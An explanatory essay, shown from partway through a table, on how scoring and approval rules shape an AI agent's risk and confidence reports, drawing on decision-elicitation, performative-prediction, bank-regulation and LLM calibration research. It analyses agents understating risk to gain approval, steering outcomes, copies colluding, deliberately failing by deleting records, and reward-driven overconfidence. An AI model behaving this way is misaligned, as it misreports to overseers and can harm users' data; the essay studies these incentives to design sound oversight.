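| 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | above 20% | 10% |
| 15% | 15% | 10% | above 20% | 15% |
| 30% | 20% | 20% | above 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | above 20% | 20% |

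Whether an approval rule makes a system understate its risks therefore depends on what happens to the reward after a refusal. A developer who saw the agent in the fourth column turn down safe work might think it was being cautious, but its reports would be as uninformative as those of an agent that always went ahead.

### Plans that never run

Economists and computer scientists encountered the problem of missing outcomes when they studied how to pay human experts for advice. Othman and Sandholm raised it in 2010. In their setting, a decision maker asks an expert how likely each option is to succeed, picks the most promising one and sees only that option's outcome. They showed that if the forecasts determine the decision without any randomness, no scoring rule can make complete honesty the expert's only best strategy. For a single expert, they still found a scoring rule that ensures honesty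 about the chosen option.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which an expert gains by lying even though she doesn't care which option is chosen. A company is choosing between solar and wind energy, and pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. The previous forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a one-third chance. If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company chooses solar, which she believes is the worse investment, and she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

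Randomness can solve this problem. In *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, Chen and Kash (2011) proved that if every option keeps some chance of being chosen, whatever the expert reports, then there is a score that makes honesty the only best strategy. Their formula divides part of the score by the probability of the option taken. For example, suppose a plan with reported risk *r* runs with probability *a*(*r*), and the agent receives a penalty of (*r* − *Y*)²/*a*(*r*) when it runs, where *Y* is the outcome. The two factors of *a*(*r*) cancel in the average, so the expected penalty is the same as if the developers had scored every report.

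This means the company sometimes runs plans it has good reason to refuse. Chen and colleagues point out that honest predictions then help a decision maker understand its options but don't let it always take the best one. The probability of taking a bad option can be as small as one likes, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that small probabilities make the experts' rewards vary widely and expose the decision maker to large losses in the worst case. If the company runs one in twenty of the migrations it would otherwise refuse, the agent's penalty on those has to be twenty times as large. If the agent honestly reports a 40% risk and the migration runs and loses data, the penalty is 7.2, which is 180 times what approval is worth. Rewards that vary this much make training noisy, and even one run in twenty may be unacceptable for a plan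 that could do irreversible harm.

Chen and Kash also assume that the expert has no stake in which option the decision maker takes. The migration agent has one, because approval is worth 0.04 to it. Running one refused plan in twenty at random gives the developers the outcomes they need to score honestly, but understating the risk still raises the chance of approval from 5% to 100%. The incentive to understate is therefore nearly intact, and the range of true risks that the agent reports as 20% shrinks only from 20%–40% to 20%–39.5%. Randomness preserves honesty only when the expert has no stake in the decision.

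Some methods avoid running bad plans on purpose. *Proxy Forecasting* has experts forecast something observable that stands in for each option's consequences, so that their scores don't depend on the decision. For the migration, that might be the result of a trial run on a copy of the database, if the trial is close enough to the real job. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that having two or more forecasters compete for a fixed total score can restore the weaker guarantee of honesty about the chosen option, even when the decision maker always picks the option that looks best. But the total is no longer fixed if all the forecasters gain from approval, as several copies of one agent might. Chen and colleagues also considered asking an expert only for a recommendation. Under fairly broad conditions, a payment can then make it in the expert's interest to recommend the decision maker's best option,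 without any randomness, but the decision maker no longer learns the probabilities.

### Charging for approval

Developers can cancel an expert's stake in a decision by subtracting its value from the expert's reward. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The mayor relies on a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner and so gains from forecasting rain. Boutilier proved that a payment keeps such an expert honest if and only if it equals a proper score minus the value to the expert of the decision taken. For the migration agent, the developers would subtract 0.04 from its reward each time the company approved a plan. This would cancel the agent's gain from approval, so only the penalty for inaccuracy would influence its report.

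To set the charge, the developers have to know what approval is worth. Boutilier showed that if the decision maker knows each of the expert's stakes to within δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. But even a small gain can make a large misstatement worthwhile, because the penalty for small errors is so mild. Suppose the developers charge 0.03 when approval is worth 0.04. The remaining 0.01 still makes it worthwhile to report any risk between 20% and 30% as 20%. If they charge 0.05, approval leaves the agent 0.01 worse off, and an agent with a true risk between 10% and 20% does better to report slightly more than 20% and be refused.

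Boutilier also considered keeping the decision rule secret or making the decision partly random. Either approach weakens the incentive to misreport without removing it, much as the random limit did in the table.

A weather forecast can always be scored, because it rains or stays dry whatever the mayor decides, and the forecaster can't influence the outcome. An agent that does the work itself can influence the outcome, and it may value approval largely for the reward it gets for finishing the job. If the developers subtract exactly that reward each time the agent earns it, only a reward for accurate forecasts remains, and Tan and colleagues' models learned to fail on purpose under such a reward. Subtracting a fixed amount for each approval avoids this, but the amount is correct only on average, since approval is worth more to an agent that expects to succeed than to one that doesn't.

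### Setting the bar to allow for exaggeration

Often the overseer can't change the reward, because another company trained the model. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, asked what an overseer should do if it controls only the approval rule. Under the Brier score, their agent earns *B a*(*c*) − *L*(*c* − *p*)², which is the payoff derived above, written in terms of success instead of risk. Their results also cover other proper scores. The overseer wants to approve exactly those plans whose chance of success is above a break-even point. If an unsupervised success is worth 1 to the company, a data loss is worth −4, and sending the plan to an engineer is worth 0, the break-even point is an 80% chance of success, or a true risk of 20%.

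Under their impossibility theorem, an agent can't be both honest and reward-maximizing if, for a meaningful share of plans, a small change in the report changes the chance of approval. A proper score peaks, on average, when the report is honest, and it is nearly flat around that peak, so slightly understating a risk barely lowers the score. But the chance of approval rises in proportion to the understatement. Under the random limit of 10–30%, understating a 25% risk by one point lowers the agent's expected score by 0.0001 and raises its expected reward from approval by 0.002. Some understatement therefore always increases the agent's total expected reward, however heavily the developers weight accuracy.

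Lovén and Tarkoma credit this core argument to Boutilier and to Chen and colleagues. They add that the overseer creates the problem by choosing the approval rule that is best for itself, which is the "endogeneity" in their title. A gentler rule could make the approval probability a straight line over the whole range of reports. Under the Brier score, that would shift nearly all reports by the same amount, and anyone who knew the amount could subtract it. But a straight line can't separate good plans from bad ones. To keep out every plan below the break-even point, the rule must give no chance of approval to any report below it. If a report of 30% confidence had any chance, agents with a true probability near 30% could report 30% and lose almost nothing in expected score. A straight line that is zero over a range of reports is zero everywhere, so the rule would approve no plans.

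The impossibility theorem assumes a smooth approval rule, but every rule that sorts plans perfectly has a jump or a kink, except in a borderline case. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to the overseer's best choice. Lovén and Tarkoma show separately that under any rule that sorts perfectly, every agent with a success probability between the break-even point and a certain higher report must exaggerate to get approval.

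That higher report, which they call the reserve, is also the way out. The overseer can let agents exaggerate and set the bar high enough to allow for it. Consider an agent exactly at the break-even point. The bar should be at the confidence where exaggerating costs this agent exactly what approval is worth, which under the Brier score is

*c* = break-even probability + √(*B*/*L*)

In their example, the break-even probability is 0.4 and *B*/*L* is 0.09, so the bar is at 0.7. Agents with a success probability between 0.4 and 0.7 all report 0.7 and get approval. Agents below 0.4 would lose more from their score by exaggerating than they would gain from approval, so they report the truth and are refused. The overseer therefore makes the same decisions it would make if it knew the true probabilities. It doesn't need to know how common good and bad plans are, because the bar depends only on the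 score, the break-even point and *B*/*L*.

The approval probability can rise gradually instead of jumping at the bar. If it climbs from 0 at a confidence of 0.4 to 1 at 0.7, along the curve (*c* − 0.4)²/0.09, every agent gets the same decision as with a sudden jump, except one exactly at the break-even point. But any continuous rule that sorts plans perfectly in this example must somewhere raise the chance of approval by at least 6.7 percentage points for each percentage point of confidence. A slightly flatter rule makes few serious mistakes, because it fails first on plans near the break-even point, where a wrong decision matters least.

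If *B*/*L* is 0.01, the company's limit of 10% for unsupervised migrations admits every migration with a true risk of up to 20%, which is exactly right if 20% is the most the company will accept. But every migration with a risk between 10% and 20% comes with an estimate of 10%, so an engineer with time to check a few of the approved ones can't tell which are more dangerous. Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge this limitation. Their solution is suitable where the report is used only to decide on approval, but it doesn't help anyone who needs the number itself, such as a clinician who reads a triage score.

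### When the bar fails

The calculation depends on the ratio *B*/*L*, which the overseer may not know. If the company assumes that the ratio is 0.01 and it is really 0.04, a limit of 10% admits true risks of up to 30%. The company could also be wrong about whether the agent exaggerates at all. Lovén and Tarkoma assume that the agent finds the most rewarding report overall, but trained models often fall short of that. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, an incentive to fail on purpose sometimes had hardly any effect. An overseer who allows for exaggeration penalizes honest systems. If the migration agent has stayed honest, a limit of 10% refuses every migration with a risk between 10% and 20%, all of which the company would have wanted to approve.

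Strict safety standards create a separate problem. If the company accepts a 20% risk and *B*/*L* is 0.04, it has to set the bar at a reported risk of zero, so every acceptable migration is reported as perfectly safe. If *B*/*L* is larger, no fixed bar works, because even an agent whose plan exceeds the acceptable risk would gain by claiming zero. Lovén and Tarkoma propose approving only some of the plans that report zero risk. At *B*/*L* = 0.08, approving half of them lowers the expected value of approval enough to keep unacceptable plans out, but the company loses half of the good ones.

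For a tolerable risk of 1%, the Brier score can support a bar only if *B* is at most one ten-thousandth of *L*, because an agent that claims zero instead of 1% loses only 0.0001*L* on average. The logarithmic score can always support a bar because its penalty for false certainty is unlimited. But with *B*/*L* at 0.04, the company would have to require a reported risk of at most about 0.007%, roughly one in 15,000, to exclude true risks above 1%. Checking from outcomes whether reports that low are informative would take an enormous number of jobs. So the method is weakest for rare and serious harms, where an approval rule would seem most useful.

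The agent in this model also loses reward for inaccuracy whether or not it gets approval. That makes sense if an engineer runs the refused plans anyway, although an engineer who repairs the backup first changes the risk the agent was forecasting. If refused plans never run, the last two columns of the table show the incentives, and the formula for the bar no longer applies.

Finally, the model covers only a single decision. Over many decisions, an overseer could compare reports with outcomes and withdraw the agent's permissions if the two diverged. Lovén and Tarkoma calculate that the number of outcomes needed to detect an exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting an exaggeration of 2 points takes about 25 times as many outcomes as detecting one of 10 points. They do not determine how the threat of losing permissions would change the agent's best report.

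Where a single reward covers both accuracy and permission to act, developers can reduce exaggeration by giving permission less weight. Reducing *B*/*L* from 0.04 to 0.0025 shrinks the largest exaggeration from 20 points to 5, and if the overseer adjusts its approval threshold to match, it approves the same plans as before.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

Bank regulation shows how people respond to a similar conflict. Banks must hold capital, meaning their owners' money, to absorb possible losses. Many estimate the risk of their own loans and trades, and a lower estimate means they need less capital. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) describes how a bank can understate its trading risk to reduce its capital requirement now, but faces higher penalties later if regulators detect the misreporting. The reduced requirement corresponds to *B* in the derivation, and the penalties correspond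 to *L*. Bank staff know the rules and can plan around them, so their behavior is better evidence of how strong such incentives are than of what training would do to a model.

In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) counted violations in banks' trading, the occasions when a bank exceeded the level of risk it had reported. If a bank means its level to hold on 99 days out of 100, it should expect two or three violations in a year of 250 trading days. Many more than that suggest that the level was too low. They found that banks had substantially more violations in the quarter after their equity capital fell. In the first draft, from 2014, they reported that a fall of one standard deviation in equity tripled the number of violations. Underreporting was especially frequent when the whole financial system was under stress, and at banks with larger trading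 operations.

Strategic reporting would produce this pattern, because a bank that is short of capital gains more from a low estimate. But a sudden rise in market volatility could also produce it, by reducing a bank's equity and making its honest estimates out of date. Under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, the expected benefit of underreporting changes abruptly at a certain point, and there is no reason to expect volatility to change at the same point. Begley and colleagues used this to separate the two explanations, and their results further supported the view that banks underreport to save capital.

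Estimates of loan risk show a similar bias. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses data on individual loans in Germany, where regulators let banks base capital requirements on their own risk models. Banks adopted this approach at different times, so the researchers could compare loans made under it with loans made under the older rules. In the 2016 version of the study, the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. For a bank where 2% of loans defaulted, that would mean an average estimate of 1% to 1.5%. The understatement was larger at banks that had more to gain from it, as the formula *B*|*a*′(*r*)|/(2*L*) would predict.

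The 2014 version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reports that loans made under banks' own models had lower official risk weights than other loans, but higher rates of default and loss. The banks also charged more interest on these loans, which suggests that the low estimates were not honest mistakes. If the banks had believed their official estimates, they would have had little reason to charge more. The higher rates probably reflect a private estimate that was closer to the truth than the one they gave the regulator.

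In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) compared the risk estimates of banks that lent to the same borrower together, in a syndicate. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. Differences between loans can't explain this, because the banks in a syndicate are judging the same risk, so their estimates should differ only because of their models, their information or their incentives. The relationship also held when Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks. The same bank reported lower risk when it had less capital, so it isn't just that poorly capitalized banks tend to have more optimistic models.

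## What happens when the estimate itself changes the outcome?

A risk estimate can change the risk even when nobody uses it to approve or refuse a plan. Suppose the engineer tests the backup more thoroughly when the migration agent reports a higher risk. A high estimate then makes data loss less likely, so it can look exaggerated afterwards even if it was reasonable. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to impose social distancing, which prevents many of the cases. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* describes self-defeating predictions of low pneumonia risk, which mislead hospital triage, and self-fulfilling predictions of high unemployment risk.

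A performative prediction is a forecast that influences what it forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term to machine learning in 2020, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word to "performative utterances" in the philosophy of language. Let *q*(*r*) be the true risk after the agent has reported *r*. A report is a fixed point if *q*(*r*) = *r*, meaning that it is true once made.

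If the risk changes smoothly with the report, at least one fixed point exists, but there may be none if a decision depends on a threshold. In an example from *Joint Scoring Rules*, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, a forecast of 70% or less means no extra care and a 90% chance of death, while a higher forecast brings extra care and lowers that chance to 20%, so no forecast can be correct. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, which denies the patient the extra care.

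### Two worked examples

As derived earlier, the average Brier penalty is the squared error of the report, (*r* − *q*)², plus an uncertainty term, *q*(1 − *q*). The report ordinarily can't affect the uncertainty term, but a performative report can because it changes *q*.

Suppose the engineer's precautions make the risk of data loss 0.5 − 0.4*r*, where *r* is the risk the agent reports. The risk then ranges from 50%, if the agent reports no risk and the engineer does nothing, to 10%, if it reports certain loss and the engineer does everything possible. The only fixed point, where the reported risk equals the resulting risk, is about 35.7%. But the agent gets a slightly smaller penalty by reporting 38.9%, because this lowers the risk to 34.4% and makes the outcome a little more predictable.

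Other forecasts are partly self-fulfilling, because a higher forecast raises the risk. For example, a newspaper's AI might forecast the probability of a bank run, and depositors might respond by withdrawing their money or leaving it in. If the AI reports a probability *r* and the risk becomes 0.1 + 0.8*r*, then 50% is the only report that matches the resulting risk, but it also gives the AI its lowest expected reward.

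| Case | Report | Resulting risk | Squared error | Uncertainty | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration, fixed point | 35.7% | 35.7% | 0 | 0.2296 | 0.2296 |
| Migration, best score | 38.9% | 34.4% | 0.0020 | 0.2258 | 0.2278 |
| Bank, fixed point | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bank, best score | 0% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Bank, equally good | 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

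The Brier score is indifferent between calming the depositors and causing a panic, since both make the outcome easier to predict.

In the migration case the agent exaggerates the risk, which errs on the side of caution, but only because the risk is below one half. When the best report is strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

*r* − *q*(*r*) = *q*′(*r*) × (*r* − ½)

where *q*′(*r*) is the rate at which the risk changes with the report. Suppose a more dangerous migration has a risk of 0.95 − 0.2*r*. The fixed point is about 79%, but the best report is 75%, after which the risk is 80%. Here precautions would bring the risk closer to 50% and make the outcome harder to predict, so the agent gains by discouraging them.

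### Why no proper scoring rule is immune

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked whether a different proper rule could avoid the problem. They proved that for every strictly proper rule, some situations have a single fixed point, yet another report scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how risks respond to reports, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 1. As with approval rules, a small misstatement barely reduces accuracy. But it shifts the risk, and every strictly proper rule gives honest forecasters higher scores at some levels of risk than at others.

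The size of the distortion depends on the scoring rule. Let *G*(*r*) be the expected score for reporting *r* when *r* is the true probability. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that the error is at most the sensitivity of the risk to the report, times the steepness of *G* divided by its curvature. For the Brier score with two outcomes, this limit is the sensitivity times the distance of the report from one half. The error in the migration report equals this limit, since 0.4 × 0.111 is 0.044, the gap between the reported 38.9% and the true 34.4%.

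Errors can be much larger than that. If each 10 points of reported risk add 4 points to the true risk and the fixed point is 33%, the best report is zero, even though the true risk is then 20%. In simulations with two outcomes, the worst errors matched the theoretical limit when the sensitivity was at most one half. In 948 random simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the reported and resulting probabilities (the square root of the summed squared differences) averaged 0.10.

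With two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing a *G* whose curvature is large relative to its slope. The exponential *G*(*r*) = e^(*Kr*) does this, because its slope divided by its curvature is 1/*K* everywhere. With *K* = 20, the migration agent's best report is 34.3% and the resulting risk is 36.3%, so the error falls from 4.4 percentage points to 2, and doubling *K* would halve it again.

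However, the rule penalizes errors far more at some risk levels than at others. With *K* = 20, the penalty for misstating a 90% risk is nearly nine million times the penalty for misstating a 10% risk by the same amount. A model trained this way might learn almost nothing about low risks. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule that keeps errors this small has a similar imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

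Even this option is unavailable when there are three or more outcomes. With two outcomes, reports vary along a single line and the rule can curve sharply along all of it, but with more outcomes, reports can vary in several directions at once, and no proper rule curves sharply enough in all of them. Some error is therefore possible under any rule. When the report has only a weak effect on the outcome, that possible error is at least proportional to the strength of the effect. This matters for agents because their tasks often have more than two possible outcomes. A migration, for example, can stop halfway.

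### Which reports training reaches

These results describe the report with the highest expected score, but some training methods don't optimize for it. Suppose developers repeatedly refit the migration agent's report to the risk that its previous report produced. If the first report is 20%, the next four are 42%, 33%, 37% and 35%, and the reports settle at the fixed point of 35.7%. With the same procedure, the bank forecaster ends up reporting 50%, even though that report scores worst. Each round treats the existing outcomes as given, so the forecaster isn't rewarded for changing them. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that several methods of this kind lead to fixed points under suitable conditions.

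Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can train an agent to favour reports that make outcomes more predictable. If the agent tries various reports and is rewarded according to each report's Brier score against the outcome that follows, these reports earn more reward and become more common. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists other routes to the same behaviour, such as developers keeping whichever of several models scored best after deployment, or a model itself searching for high-scoring predictions.

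*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the effects of deployed predictions out of the training signal. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and developers may not choose between versions based on how each version's predictions turned out. The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own reports. If there are several fixed points, meaning predictions that would be accurate once reported, separate code picks one using criteria that people can inspect. The paper sets out requirements for such a system rather than a finished design.

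People can react to an AI's predictions even if it was trained on a fixed dataset. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI that always predicted that participants would take both of two boxes became significantly more accurate over time. Its accuracy rose because the participants changed their behaviour, so the rise wasn't evidence that the AI had become better at forecasting.

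### Audits and a corrected score

Another approach is to penalize misreporting directly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an expert whose forecast moves the true probability toward the forecast, and adds an audit whose expected penalty grows with the distance between the forecast and the original probability. Suppose a bank has a 20% risk of a run, and a forecast moves that risk a quarter of the way toward the forecast. Without audits, the expert's best report under the Brier score is 5%, and the resulting risk is about 16%. An expected audit penalty equal to the square of the misstatement raises the best report to 15%, and one ten times as large raises it to 19.3%.

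The best report never reaches 20%. Chan proved that under any strictly proper rule, the original probability is the best report only if it is 0, ½ or 1, however large the audit penalty. The proof also covers forecasts that push the probability toward one half, as when voters stay home because their candidate seems certain to win.

Chan proposes paying the expert a constant amount and letting only the audit depend on the report, so that the expert has no reason to influence the outcome. For a human expert, this would be a salary with a penalty for lying, and an auditor might find the lie in the expert's documents. Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an AI system. The audit also has to detect how far the report was from the original probability, and an overseer who could measure that directly would have little need for the report.

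Boeken and colleagues avoid this by estimating the uncertain part of the Brier penalty from outcomes and removing it. Suppose the agent gives the same report *r* for *n* similar migrations, and a fraction *m* of them lose data. The penalty is then

(*r* − *m*)² − *m*(1 − *m*)/(*n* − 1)

On average this equals (*r* − *q*)², which is zero only at a fixed point. The method needs at least two comparable cases, and with few cases the penalty is noisy. It also doesn't favor one fixed point over another. In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate once published, so a forecaster could honestly announce a probable run when a forecast of 10% would have been equally accurate.

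### Predictors that compete

A decision maker can also ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. The hospital would ask for the patient's chance of dying with extra care and without it. If the forecast can affect the patient only through the hospital's choice of care, the true chances are fixed at 20% with extra care and 90% without it.

In this example, a patient has a 20% risk of death with extra care and a 90% risk without it. A forecaster estimates both risks, but the hospital will observe only one outcome, which gives the forecaster an incentive to lie. If it answers honestly, the patient gets the care and the average Brier penalty is 0.16. If it claims a 95% risk of death with extra care, the hospital withholds the care and the average penalty falls to 0.09, because an outcome with a 90% risk is easier to predict than one with a 20% risk.

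*Joint Scoring Rules* removes this gain by using two or more predictors and subtracting the others' average score from each predictor's own. Withholding care would reduce both predictors' penalties by 0.07, so the benefit cancels out. Once the hospital has chosen, each predictor can improve its relative score only by predicting the outcome of that choice more accurately.

The hospital also needs a rule for when the predictors disagree. In the main version, it uses the more favourable forecast for each option. If one predictor falsely claims that care is useless, the claim has no effect as long as the other reports 20%. If both make the claim, either can gain by reporting 20% instead, because the hospital will then provide care and the rival's 95% forecast will lose badly. A predictor that makes withholding care look too good loses to a rival that reports the true 90%.

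The paper's guarantee of honesty about the chosen option holds in every equilibrium, meaning whenever no predictor could score better by changing only its own report. In these equilibria, the decision maker always chooses the option it would prefer if it knew the truth. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores can guarantee this, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce the incentive by accident. Averaging the forecasts also works for two predictors. With three or more, one honest predictor may be unable to shift the average enough to get a good option chosen when the others have reported it as bad. *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that the guarantee still holds if groups of predictors can work together to exploit such errors.

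Forecasts for rejected options may still be wrong, since nobody tests them. Choosing at random solves this, as it does with a single forecaster, but here the decision maker only needs to choose among options it would be willing to take.

The experiment used a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker tended to choose actions with better predicted results. Training deliberately rewarded models for influencing that choice. Models without zero-sum scores became the most accurate about chosen actions, but their accuracy across all actions soon fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy and the decision maker's results kept rising.

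A second test started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Zero-sum training between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for manipulation. These results are encouraging for the mechanism, but they come from simple probability predictors rather than agents forecasting their own work.

### What would break the competition

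The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Suppose one of the hospital's two predictors knows nothing and always says 50%. Its penalty is 0.25 whatever the hospital does, so subtracting its score no longer cancels the other's gain from a predictable outcome. If the hospital averages the forecasts, the informed predictor can again claim that the risk would be 95% with extra care. The averages become 72.5% with care and 70% without, so the hospital withholds it, and the informed predictor's relative score rises from 0.09 to 0.16. Two copies of one model would differ less in what they know, and the experiment suggests that small differences are tolerable, but the theory doesn't yet cover such differences.

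Similar copies may find it easier to collude, however. Two predictors that tell the same lie both score zero, as they would if both were honest. Lying can't raise their combined score, but if both also gain from approval, they both benefit from lying as long as neither breaks the arrangement. The problem is harder still if the overseer doesn't know what a forecaster wants. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) proves that if forecasters with different hidden preferences could each hold any belief, honest reporting is possible only if the decision doesn't depend on the report.

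The options also have to be specific. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of a diner who asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant but doesn't say what they would order. A prediction that they won't enjoy the meal could lead them to order something cheap, which would make the prediction come true. An estimate could similarly affect how the engineer carries out "Test the backup first", because they might test one table or all of them.

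Finally, the predictors must not be able to affect the outcome except through their forecasts. If the migration agent competes against an honest predictor that puts the risk at 20%, it can still forecast certain data loss and then fail on purpose by deleting the records. Its penalty is zero and its rival's is 0.64. The rule of believing the more favourable forecast would even let the migration go ahead, because the rival put the risk at only 20%. This kind of competition therefore suits forecasters that are separate from the agent doing the work.

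## What does reinforcement learning do to stated confidence?

Much of the reinforcement learning that teaches language models to reason rewards only outcomes, so in theory a model could finish training with any pattern of stated confidence. In practice, most models end up claiming near certainty. Something in training may reward confident statements, or the model may have started out overconfident and never been corrected. These two causes need different remedies, because removing a reward for confidence won't help a model whose confidence was never scored.

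### A guess earns more than "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that right-or-wrong grading always favours guessing. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. At least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so giving that answer has an expected score above 0. For example, a guess with a 2% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.02, while "I don't know" always scores 0.

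Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with how developers compare models. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters of it wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error lost one point, but lowered it from 0.71 to 0.61 when errors carried no penalty, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have discarded it.

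Changing the reward during training also changes the behaviour. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B received a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. The model had rarely declined to answer before this training. Afterwards it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, another set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Declining every question would guarantee the full reward, so the training evidently did not come close to maximizing it. Developers can also reward "I don't know" less than a right answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" could reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

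Right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing without rewarding overstated confidence. A model could give its best guess, add that the guess has a 2% chance of being right, and earn exactly what it would have earned by claiming certainty, so something else must explain an inflated percentage. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* is similarly careful about the cause, saying that evaluations don't directly produce hallucinations but that most of them encourage guessing.

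### Reward models that favour high confidence

One explanation comes from training on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as the reward. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models respond to stated confidence itself. They took pairs of better and worse answers and attached random confidence scores out of 10, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models consistently rated the same answer higher with a high confidence score than with a low one, even when it was the worse answer of its pair.

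Two of Leng and colleagues' versions of Llama3-8B show how this bias affects training. For the ordinary version, no training prompt asked for a confidence, so the reward model never rated one. For the other version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one, and the same biased reward model rated the answer and the confidence together. Leng and colleagues tested both versions on six collections of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The version that had stated its confidence in training was worse calibrated in nine of the twelve comparisons. On CommonsenseQA without reasoning, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.22, against 0.17 for the ordinary version, and its AUROC was 0.51 against 0.58, although the two were about equally accurate. The same comparison with Mistral-7B gave mixed results, so the bias doesn't always have a visible effect.

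They also tried two remedies, neither of which needs known correct answers. One retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones, which lowered the CommonsenseQA error to 0.12. The other removes the stated confidence before the reward model rates the answer. Higher confidence then adds to the reward if the rating is above a running average and subtracts from it if the rating is below. This lowered the error to 0.05. However, the adjustment is linear in the stated confidence, like the reward based on plain distance, so the report that earns the most reward is always 0 or 100%. The low error probably depends on training stopping before the model's reports reach those extremes.

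### Confidence that training never corrects

A model can also become more overconfident when no reward depends on its stated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on correctness alone and asked for its confidence only when they tested it. They trained it on questions from HotpotQA-Modified, the collection with passages removed, and tested it on held-out questions of the same kind and on six other collections, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and common sense.

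Outcome-only training seems to have raised the model's average confidence both on HotpotQA and on the other collections, rather than improving its self-assessment on familiar questions and damaging it elsewhere. The ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA and rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on the other collections. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence rose from about 93% to about 100% in both cases, while accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% on HotpotQA and only from 53.3% to 53.9% elsewhere.

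The model's confidence therefore rose by about 7 points on both HotpotQA and the other collections. Its accuracy rose by 23 points on HotpotQA, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but by less than 1 point on the other collections, where the gap widened. The AUROC after training was 0.50 on both, as expected of a model that claims certainty nearly every time. It is less clear why confidence rose at all. Confident reasoning may have accompanied right answers and become more common with them, as following suggestions did in Soubki and colleagues' experiment, but Damani and colleagues did not test this.

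Confidence doesn't always rise, either. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with an outcome-only reward. On problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, accuracy rose from 59% to 71% and a smoothed version of the ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.22. Adding accuracy and ECE gives an average confidence of 92% before training and 93% after, so calibration improved because accuracy rose while confidence barely changed. Leng and colleagues describe ordinary training as harmful to calibration, but their ordinarily trained version of Llama3-8B shows a similar improvement. Its ECE was lower than the starting model's in nine of twelve comparisons, and it fell most on school mathematics, where accuracy rose by 19 points.

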